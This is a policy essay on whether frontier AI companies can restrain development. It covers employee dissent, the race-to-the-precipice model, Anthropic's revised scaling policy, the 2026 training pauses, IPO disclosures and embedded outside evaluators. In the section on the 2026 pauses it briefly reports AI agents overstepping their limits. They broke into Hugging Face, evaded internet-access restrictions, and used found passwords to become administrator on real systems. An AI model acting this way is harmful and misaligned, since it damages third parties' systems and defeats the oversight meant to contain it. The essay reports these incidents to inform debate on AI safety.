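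Google's withdrawal may have delayed Maven but did not end it. Other firms took up the work, above all the data company Palantir, which won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System in 2024. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

In February 2025, after less than seven years, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership, in which they thought democracies should lead. Employees had persuaded the company to hold back, rivals had taken on the work it gave up, and the company then cited competition between states as a reason to drop its restraint. Its staff also had less influence by then. In 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with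 the Israeli government.

Maven therefore supports premise 2 at the level of companies, but it counts against the idea that employees are powerless. For several years, employees changed what one of the world's largest companies did, but they could not change what the Pentagon wanted, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

### Five days at OpenAI

The OpenAI revolt of November 2023 was larger and faster. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

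After the board dismissed Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave at once, so the company could not have replaced them. Leaving would have cost them little, because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. They seemed likely to lose more by staying under the board, because the dismissal had put in doubt a deal in which they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of roughly $86 billion.

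Loyalty counted too. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return. The board never gave safety as its reason, so the revolt should not be read as a vote against safety. But in this case money, loyalty and the offer of another job all favoured Altman's side, and an employee who wants to slow her company down usually has to act against all three.

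### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of several companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They say that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

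The number of signatures grew from 1,134 in an early report to the 1,324 that the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog. The signatories include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Almost nobody signed from xAI, as the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes. He also reproduces a count of signatures at three companies soon after publication, set against their headcounts on LinkedIn:

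| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares understate support among researchers, because the headcounts include everyone from lawyers to sales staff. Even so, most employees did not sign a request that would have required very little sacrifice from them.

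Those who did sign want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposes stopping. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new powers won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

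So the letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they want to slow down now. Signatories could agree on it because it asks only for preparation. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the wording softened the danger for this reason. Companies were no more united than their staff. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out.

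The letter commits none of its signatories to do anything differently at work, although they include a chief executive and several chief scientists.

### Resignations and dissent in 2026

Coxon was not the first to leave. A safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in the year to write poetry, warning that the world was in danger, and others had left OpenAI and Google over similar fears. But Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation thread of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI. Coxon was more careful than the headlines suggested. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to later.

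In late November the dissent turned to the models themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. The sources were anonymous, so we cannot tell how many people hold the first view. But neither company rejected the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Six days later Amodei confirmed part of the report in an essay, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

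There is little evidence that departures have slowed any company. When Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, it disbanded the team they had led, and four months later it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Leike went to Anthropic. Departures of safety researchers are also a poor test, because a company that loses them may move faster. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure could in principle slow Anthropic a little, but he was one person who had been there four months. Anthropic put its "regrettable attrition", the loss of people a company wanted to keep, at 1% in the year to September, according to Freedom Bunker. With so few leaving, nobody can know whether a larger exodus would slow a company down.

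On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in pretraining, which he attributed to the need for better safeguards, not to a shortage of staff. Pressure from employees may still have contributed, since the delay came during open dissent.

The evidence that staff influence policy from inside is better, though people dispute it. Researchers told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a public backlash. Even on the researchers' account,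 they changed which policies OpenAI supports rather than how fast it builds AI.

### What employees can change

Employees can inform the levels above them, which otherwise depend on what companies choose to disclose. After Mills's November report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the staff concerned, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. But staff who speak take a risk. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information.

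The law protects only some of them. Since January 2026, a California statute known as SB 53 has forbidden frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. But it has two large gaps:

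- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect a post on social media or a conversation with a journalist.

Other laws help employees mainly when a company has broken a rule. Now that Anthropic is a public company, for example, federal law protects staff who report that it has deceived its shareholders. But training an extremely capable model is generally legal, so an employee whose only complaint is that the company is going too fast may have no violation to report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report dangers as well as violations.

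Refusing together would put more pressure on a company than reporting to officials. Nobody wants to go first, but a conditional commitment could solve that. The engineer in the earlier example would lose 3 years' pay by leaving and gain safety worth 0.1 years' pay from each person who leaves, herself included. Suppose she and her colleagues promise to leave only if at least 60 of them sign. If fewer sign, she stays and loses nothing. If hers is the sixtieth signature, she gains safety worth 6 years' pay and loses 3 years' pay, so signing is worthwhile.

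The pledge is weak because a sixty-first person can stay, keep her pay and still benefit from the safety that the others' resignations bring. If everyone hopes to be that person, the pledge never reaches 60 signatures. The organisers could require nearly everyone in a small, named team to sign, so that each signature is needed, but then a few holdouts can block it. Employees could also give up less by promising to refuse one task, such as a particular training run, instead of resigning. American labour law protects workers who act together over their own working conditions, but it is less clear that it covers a refusal based on danger to the public.

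If *Pacing the Frontier* is right that companies may soon automate AI research, researchers will become easier to replace, and their threat to stop work will lose much of its force. A pledge to stop would also have to cover more than one company, because if only Anthropic's researchers stopped, OpenAI's would keep working.

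## What happens when one company slows down alone?

The usual answer is that a competitor overtakes the company and builds the same system with less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

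### The race model

Several teams (*n* of them) race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum µ. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't affect that probability, because the losers never finish their AIs.

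A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions adds only 1 point to a score that depends mostly on its capability, but if µ is 0.1, the team that takes the fewest precautions nearly always wins.

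Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each has an even chance of winning. When one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and each extra win is worth *s* to it, because *s* is the chance that its AI doesn't fail. But its AI also becomes one point more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. A team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as *s* is greater than one half. Both teams end up with a safety level of one half, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

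For any number of teams, the same reasoning gives

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the result is 1 or more.

Suppose that one of the two teams goes back to complete safety by itself. It wins only if its capability beats its rival's by more than half a point, which happens one time in eight. The chance of a disaster falls from 50% to 44%, but the careful team's expected payoff halves, from 0.25 to 0.125, while its rival's rises from 0.25 to 0.44.

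If both teams chose complete safety, there would be no disaster and each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But either team could raise its payoff to about 0.54 by lowering its safety to 0.82. The other team's best reply would then be to lower its own safety to about 0.70, and the two would keep undercutting each other until safety reached one half. A team that dropped straight from complete safety to one half would get only 0.44, so the race starts with a small cut in safety.

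The next table applies the paper's formulas to this case and to three variations that each change one number. The last three columns show how the chance of a disaster depends on what the teams know about their capabilities.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
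| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. It always becomes safer when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more to winning. The one case where more teams make the race safer is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

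Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the race is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A weak team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a strong team that knows a rival is close behind will hurry. Which kind of knowledge does more harm depends on the other values in the model, as the last two rows show.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by going just below 0.2, and would do so because a one-in-five chance of success is better than losing. If the leader chooses 0.3, the second team can overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which guarantees a disaster. The leader therefore chooses 0.3. A lead twice as large would let it choose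 twice the safety level. Today's frontier developers are closest to this case, because public tests rank their models every few weeks.

### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include customers. In a forum discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a commenter pointed out that developers need some safety for their systems to be useful at all. If buyers avoid an AI system that deletes their files or breaks into other people's computers, some precautions pay for themselves. Another suggestion in the discussion was to add a government regulator to the model.

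The model also leaves out liability. A disaster hurts every team equally, so the team that caused it faces no extra penalty. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models development as a series of many steps, in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly, while careless ones bear the risk of an accident themselves. Real companies fall between the two models, since a court can make a company pay for a data breach but not for a disaster that destroys civilization.

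In the model, capability comes from chance, whereas real companies buy much of theirs. The model therefore leaves out investors, who can reward a real company for speed or refuse it money. It also includes only one race, so a company cannot slow down for a month, see what its rivals do, and decide again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) changes several of these assumptions. In its model, research itself creates a danger that all the companies share, and a new capability brings profit, risk and outside attention only after a lag. Because of this lag, rivals can't see for months that a company has postponed a training run, so they have little to respond to unless the company tells them and they believe it.

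### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic tried to commit itself to unilateral restraint before anyone else did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of danger and the safeguards each level required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise.

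Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

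Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Its tests could no longer show that a model was safe in biology, but they could not show that it was dangerous either, so it was hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report had found that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

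All this is close to premise 2, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because of a prediction, not because it had paused and lost out to a rival. Its experience until then had been fairly good. In May 2025 it had introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that followed its example. These policies spread easily partly because they had not yet forced any company to stop.

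The new version still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with models that capable can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

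The first of these promises is almost the rule from the race model, in which the leader is as safe as its lead allows. It offers the least protection when the race is close, and Amodei estimates that the American companies are usually only a few months apart. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. If so, the old pledge was weaker than many readers believed, and the new text at least states the condition openly. But any competitor or employee who had relied on the old pledge learned that a company can rewrite such a promise before it has to keep it.

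### The pauses of 2026

Despite having dropped the pledge, Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026, and so did OpenAI.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | About four months, February to June | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced in August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
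| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Safety and security |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date given in September | An agent that got round limits on internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | Poor results in safety tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Precaution |
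| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to build its successors | 14 days per model | Precaution |

The Mythos delay was the longest with a known end. Anthropic announced in April that it would withhold a preview of the model from the public, and on 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. In October Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his proposals. The delay didn't fully protect the model, since an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement.

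In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced the wider pause and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards.

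At the end of September OpenAI went further and gave up a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. But OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and within a month thezvi was expecting a GPT-6.2.

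Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments during the summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security evaluations, the company later told investors. One found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more passwords and changed the system's settings.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November differs from most of these because it postpones the training of a new model rather than the release of a finished one. Postponing pretraining delays the next model, whereas a company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally to write code and run experiments, so its next model may arrive just as soon. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January,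 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Even so, the delay is partial. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is continuing research on a smaller scale. Amodei expects this work to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems. It has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and postponed full internal use of one advanced model.

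The 14-day wait is smaller still. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and staff can keep working with older models. Amodei thinks a law should require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors, but we would also expect it from premise 1. If rivals are three months behind, a 90-day wait could use up a company's whole lead, whereas 14 days would use at most about a sixth of it.

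Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software engineer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see when training begins. Some critics suspect that the company simply missed its schedule and described the delay as restraint. The engineer doubts that, because Anthropic told investors in October that it had postponed the run by "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

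### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic's competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last one topped a ranking of coding agents. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index.

Neither company was taking advantage of Anthropic's delay, however. They had trained these models earlier, and the model that Anthropic postponed would not have been ready in November anyway. If Anthropic falls behind, it will show only in 2027, when its next generation of models comes out later than planned.

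OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and the early evidence doesn't suggest that this hurt the company. GPT-6 Astra came out soon after the pause and was a success. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September in response. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published on thezvi, concludes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, the same quarter as the pause. Two weeks is probably too short to change such a result, but that also means a company can pause that long without losing ground to its rivals.

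The release of Opus 5.5 is better evidence for the argument. It came ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Anthropic had been losing ground. This fits the laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which trailing players were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain the players' choices. Anthropic explained the release differently. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, described the company's position as "pacing, not pausing". Anthropic said its call for a slower pace was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research, which Opus 5.5 could not do.

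Both explanations may be true. A company can sincerely want to slow down the next generation of models and still need to sell the current one. But it can always use the same reasoning again a few months later, when the next generation has become the current one.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November produced unusually good evidence about what a company loses by restraining itself, because a company that sells shares must describe its risks and can be sued if it misleads buyers. The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, runs to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One risk is that new models may develop so quickly that the company has too little time to evaluate and safeguard them.

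*Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (TechCentral.ie) reports that Anthropic warned investors its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, and that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic had also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business.

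A company with these figures cannot stop releasing models for long. Six months without a new one would not necessarily cost it 80% of its revenue, because many customers would keep using the model they already had unless a competitor offered something better. But nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts, so a competitor could take a large share of its business quickly. If every company paused, those customers would have no better model to switch to, which suggests that the companies face a dilemma rather than a deadlock.

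Anthropic could still afford some delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so shareholders who want more speed cannot simply vote them out. But those shareholders can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise more money and reduces its employees' wealth.

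thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, is sceptical about how far the founders would use this freedom. In his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators by itself but that the rest of its plan to slow down had to apply to the whole industry. The company also described AI that improves AI as central to its business, and said it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve it. He thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Wang and Soni add a figure for what it was already paying. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

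### Did investors punish restraint?

Investors reacted badly to the idea of a general slowdown. AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Amodei published his September essay and Altman and Musk agreed with him. This would be expected if investors believed that all the companies might slow down together, which would also delay profits for chipmakers and data centres.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that expectations of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion in October, and connects the fall with slower sales growth, which dropped from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. The Mythos delay probably didn't cause the sales slowdown, because it ended in June, before the weak quarter began. thezvi lists more likely causes, including unpopular models and a strong competitor. Investors who knew from the prospectus that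 Anthropic had postponed a training run still bought about $81 billion of its shares, in the largest flotation on record.

The shares rose by 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay. They had fallen below their issue price of $83 the week before. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares, which were joining a group of widely followed stock indexes at the close of trading that day. The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay. The rise therefore shows, at most, that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

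OpenAI has not faced this test. Altman called a 2026 flotation "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027. The Los Angeles Times links the decision to growing safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Because its shares were not publicly traded, OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without risking an immediate fall in its share price.

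### Does the record support the argument?

Someone who accepts the argument can point out that the companies gave up little. Most of the pauses lasted weeks or covered only part of the work, and several followed an incident or a failed test. The companies kept releasing products between pauses. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its flotation, although only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

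The pauses also look small compared with the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the company from inside between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and kept up the doubled speed for the rest, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as it used to.

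The companies' decisions to stop at all support the opposite reading. OpenAI abandoned a planned release of its flagship line while rivals were about to launch theirs. Anthropic postponed a major training run a few weeks before the largest flotation in history, though no incident had forced it to. Its policy seems not to have required the delay, since it promised one only if Anthropic had a clear lead or its competitors were equally careful. Neither decision fits the view that competition always determines what a company does.

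Companies also have private reasons to pause, which the race model leaves out and which make some of this less surprising. Anthropic postponed its training run partly to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them would also take the company's lead, so the extra security partly serves to keep the company ahead. A model that fails its safety tests is also a bad product, and a model that attacks strangers' computers can bring lawsuits and investigations. Companies will pause for such reasons whatever their rivals do, perhaps for days or months, but they will resume when pausing no longer benefits them, even if the danger to everyone else remains.

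It is harder to show that rivals followed. OpenAI's pauses came before Anthropic's November delay and responded to OpenAI's own incidents, and no competitor is known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic did. The race model gives more reason to expect imitation than people who cite it tend to assume. In the two-team example, if one team raises its safety level from 0.5 to 1, the other's best response rises from 0.5 to 0.82, because it no longer has to gamble to keep up. The second team still keeps a small advantage. But one team has to go first and accept the loss, and the other has to notice.

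The record of 2026 shows that a company can slow down alone. A rich company with a popular product can withstand a delay of some weeks, and perhaps a few months. No company has yet tried to stop at a dangerous threshold and stay stopped while a rival crosses it, as the most worried researchers ask. On the day Amodei announced his delay, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. It asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment but announced no delay of its own.

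## Can companies restrain themselves by agreement?

If several companies agreed to slow down together, none would have to go first and hope the others followed. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, listed five conditions that make such an agreement more likely. It helps if the companies trust one another, have a lot to gain if they all show restraint, and have a lot to lose if none does. It also helps if a company would lose little when its rivals break their word and gain little by breaking its own.

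An invented example shows how the conditions work together. Two companies each decide whether to delay a new model by three months. If both delay, each gains 10, in whatever units they care about. If neither does, both stay at 0. If only one delays, it loses 6 and the other gains 8. Each company does best by matching the other, so this is a trust dilemma. A company that puts the chance of the other delaying at *p* should delay when

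10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 8*p*

which means when *p* is above 75%. Each row of the next table changes one number and leaves the others alone.

| Condition | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | If both delay, each gains 14 instead of 10 | 50% |
| Low exposure | A company that delays alone loses 2 instead of 6 | 50% |
| Low advantage | A company that carries on alone gains 4 instead of 8 | 50% |
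| Shared downside | If neither delays, each loses 4 instead of nothing | 50% |

The fifth condition is trust, which is *p* in the example. Trust would not help if a company could gain 12 by carrying on while its rival delayed, because the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma.

An AI company's advantage from defecting is hard to estimate. Askell and her colleagues admit that being first may not be worth much, because followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests being first is currently worth a good deal. Askell and her colleagues also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make the assumption come true. An executive who is sure her rivals will cheat has little reason to keep a promise to them.

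### Promises since 2024

| Date | Who promised | What they promised | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Seoul | 16 companies, later 20 | To set limits on risk and not build or release models beyond them | No outside body | Bad publicity |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | To give outside evaluators access like an employee's | The evaluators | A critical public report |
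| 29 September 2026, White House | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors or evaluators | No legal penalty |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | A delayed training run and a 14-day wait before new models help build their successors | Mainly Anthropic | Bad publicity |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Nothing binding yet; it proposed limits for every developer | Undecided | Undecided |

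The Seoul commitments are the oldest of these and the only ones with a long record. Companies made them at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, and the signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to state what level of risk the company would find intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below that level.

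Under this promise to stop, each company wrote its own definition of an intolerable risk and could revise it later. METR, a non-profit evaluator, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with a published policy by the end of 2025, including all the leading American developers. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It said it would finish the policy within three months and took about six.

Publishing a policy is also easier than following it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and Google faced no penalty beyond critical press coverage.

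Companies have also weakened their most demanding promise. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes most of its delays depend on what competitors do. Clauses like these reduce the risk that a company falls behind by keeping a safeguard its rivals lack. But they also make each company's promise depend on the conduct of its least careful rival, which makes the promise hard to trust.

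### Have the embedded evaluators started work?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed to start with the problem of trust. He argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems might do once they were more capable. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

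Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would let a team of outsiders work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first, which he considers the key to verifying any promise about pace.

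Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman replied that day that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, which requires much less of a company than giving outsiders a desk.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team of evaluators from METR had started work and begun to receive the promised access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and internal tools. When UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* was published, OpenAI had only promised a similar arrangement.

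Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluation that Anthropic is building. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customers' data, legally privileged matters and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can insist on removing such details from a report but cannot block publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

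These terms address a common complaint that companies control what their safety reviewers may see and publish. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving would have been hard to produce from outside the company. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks a team of only six people will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors keep resident examiners inside the largest banks, but Krell points out that a large bank gets whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. A bigger difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can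 order the bank to change course, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish what it finds.

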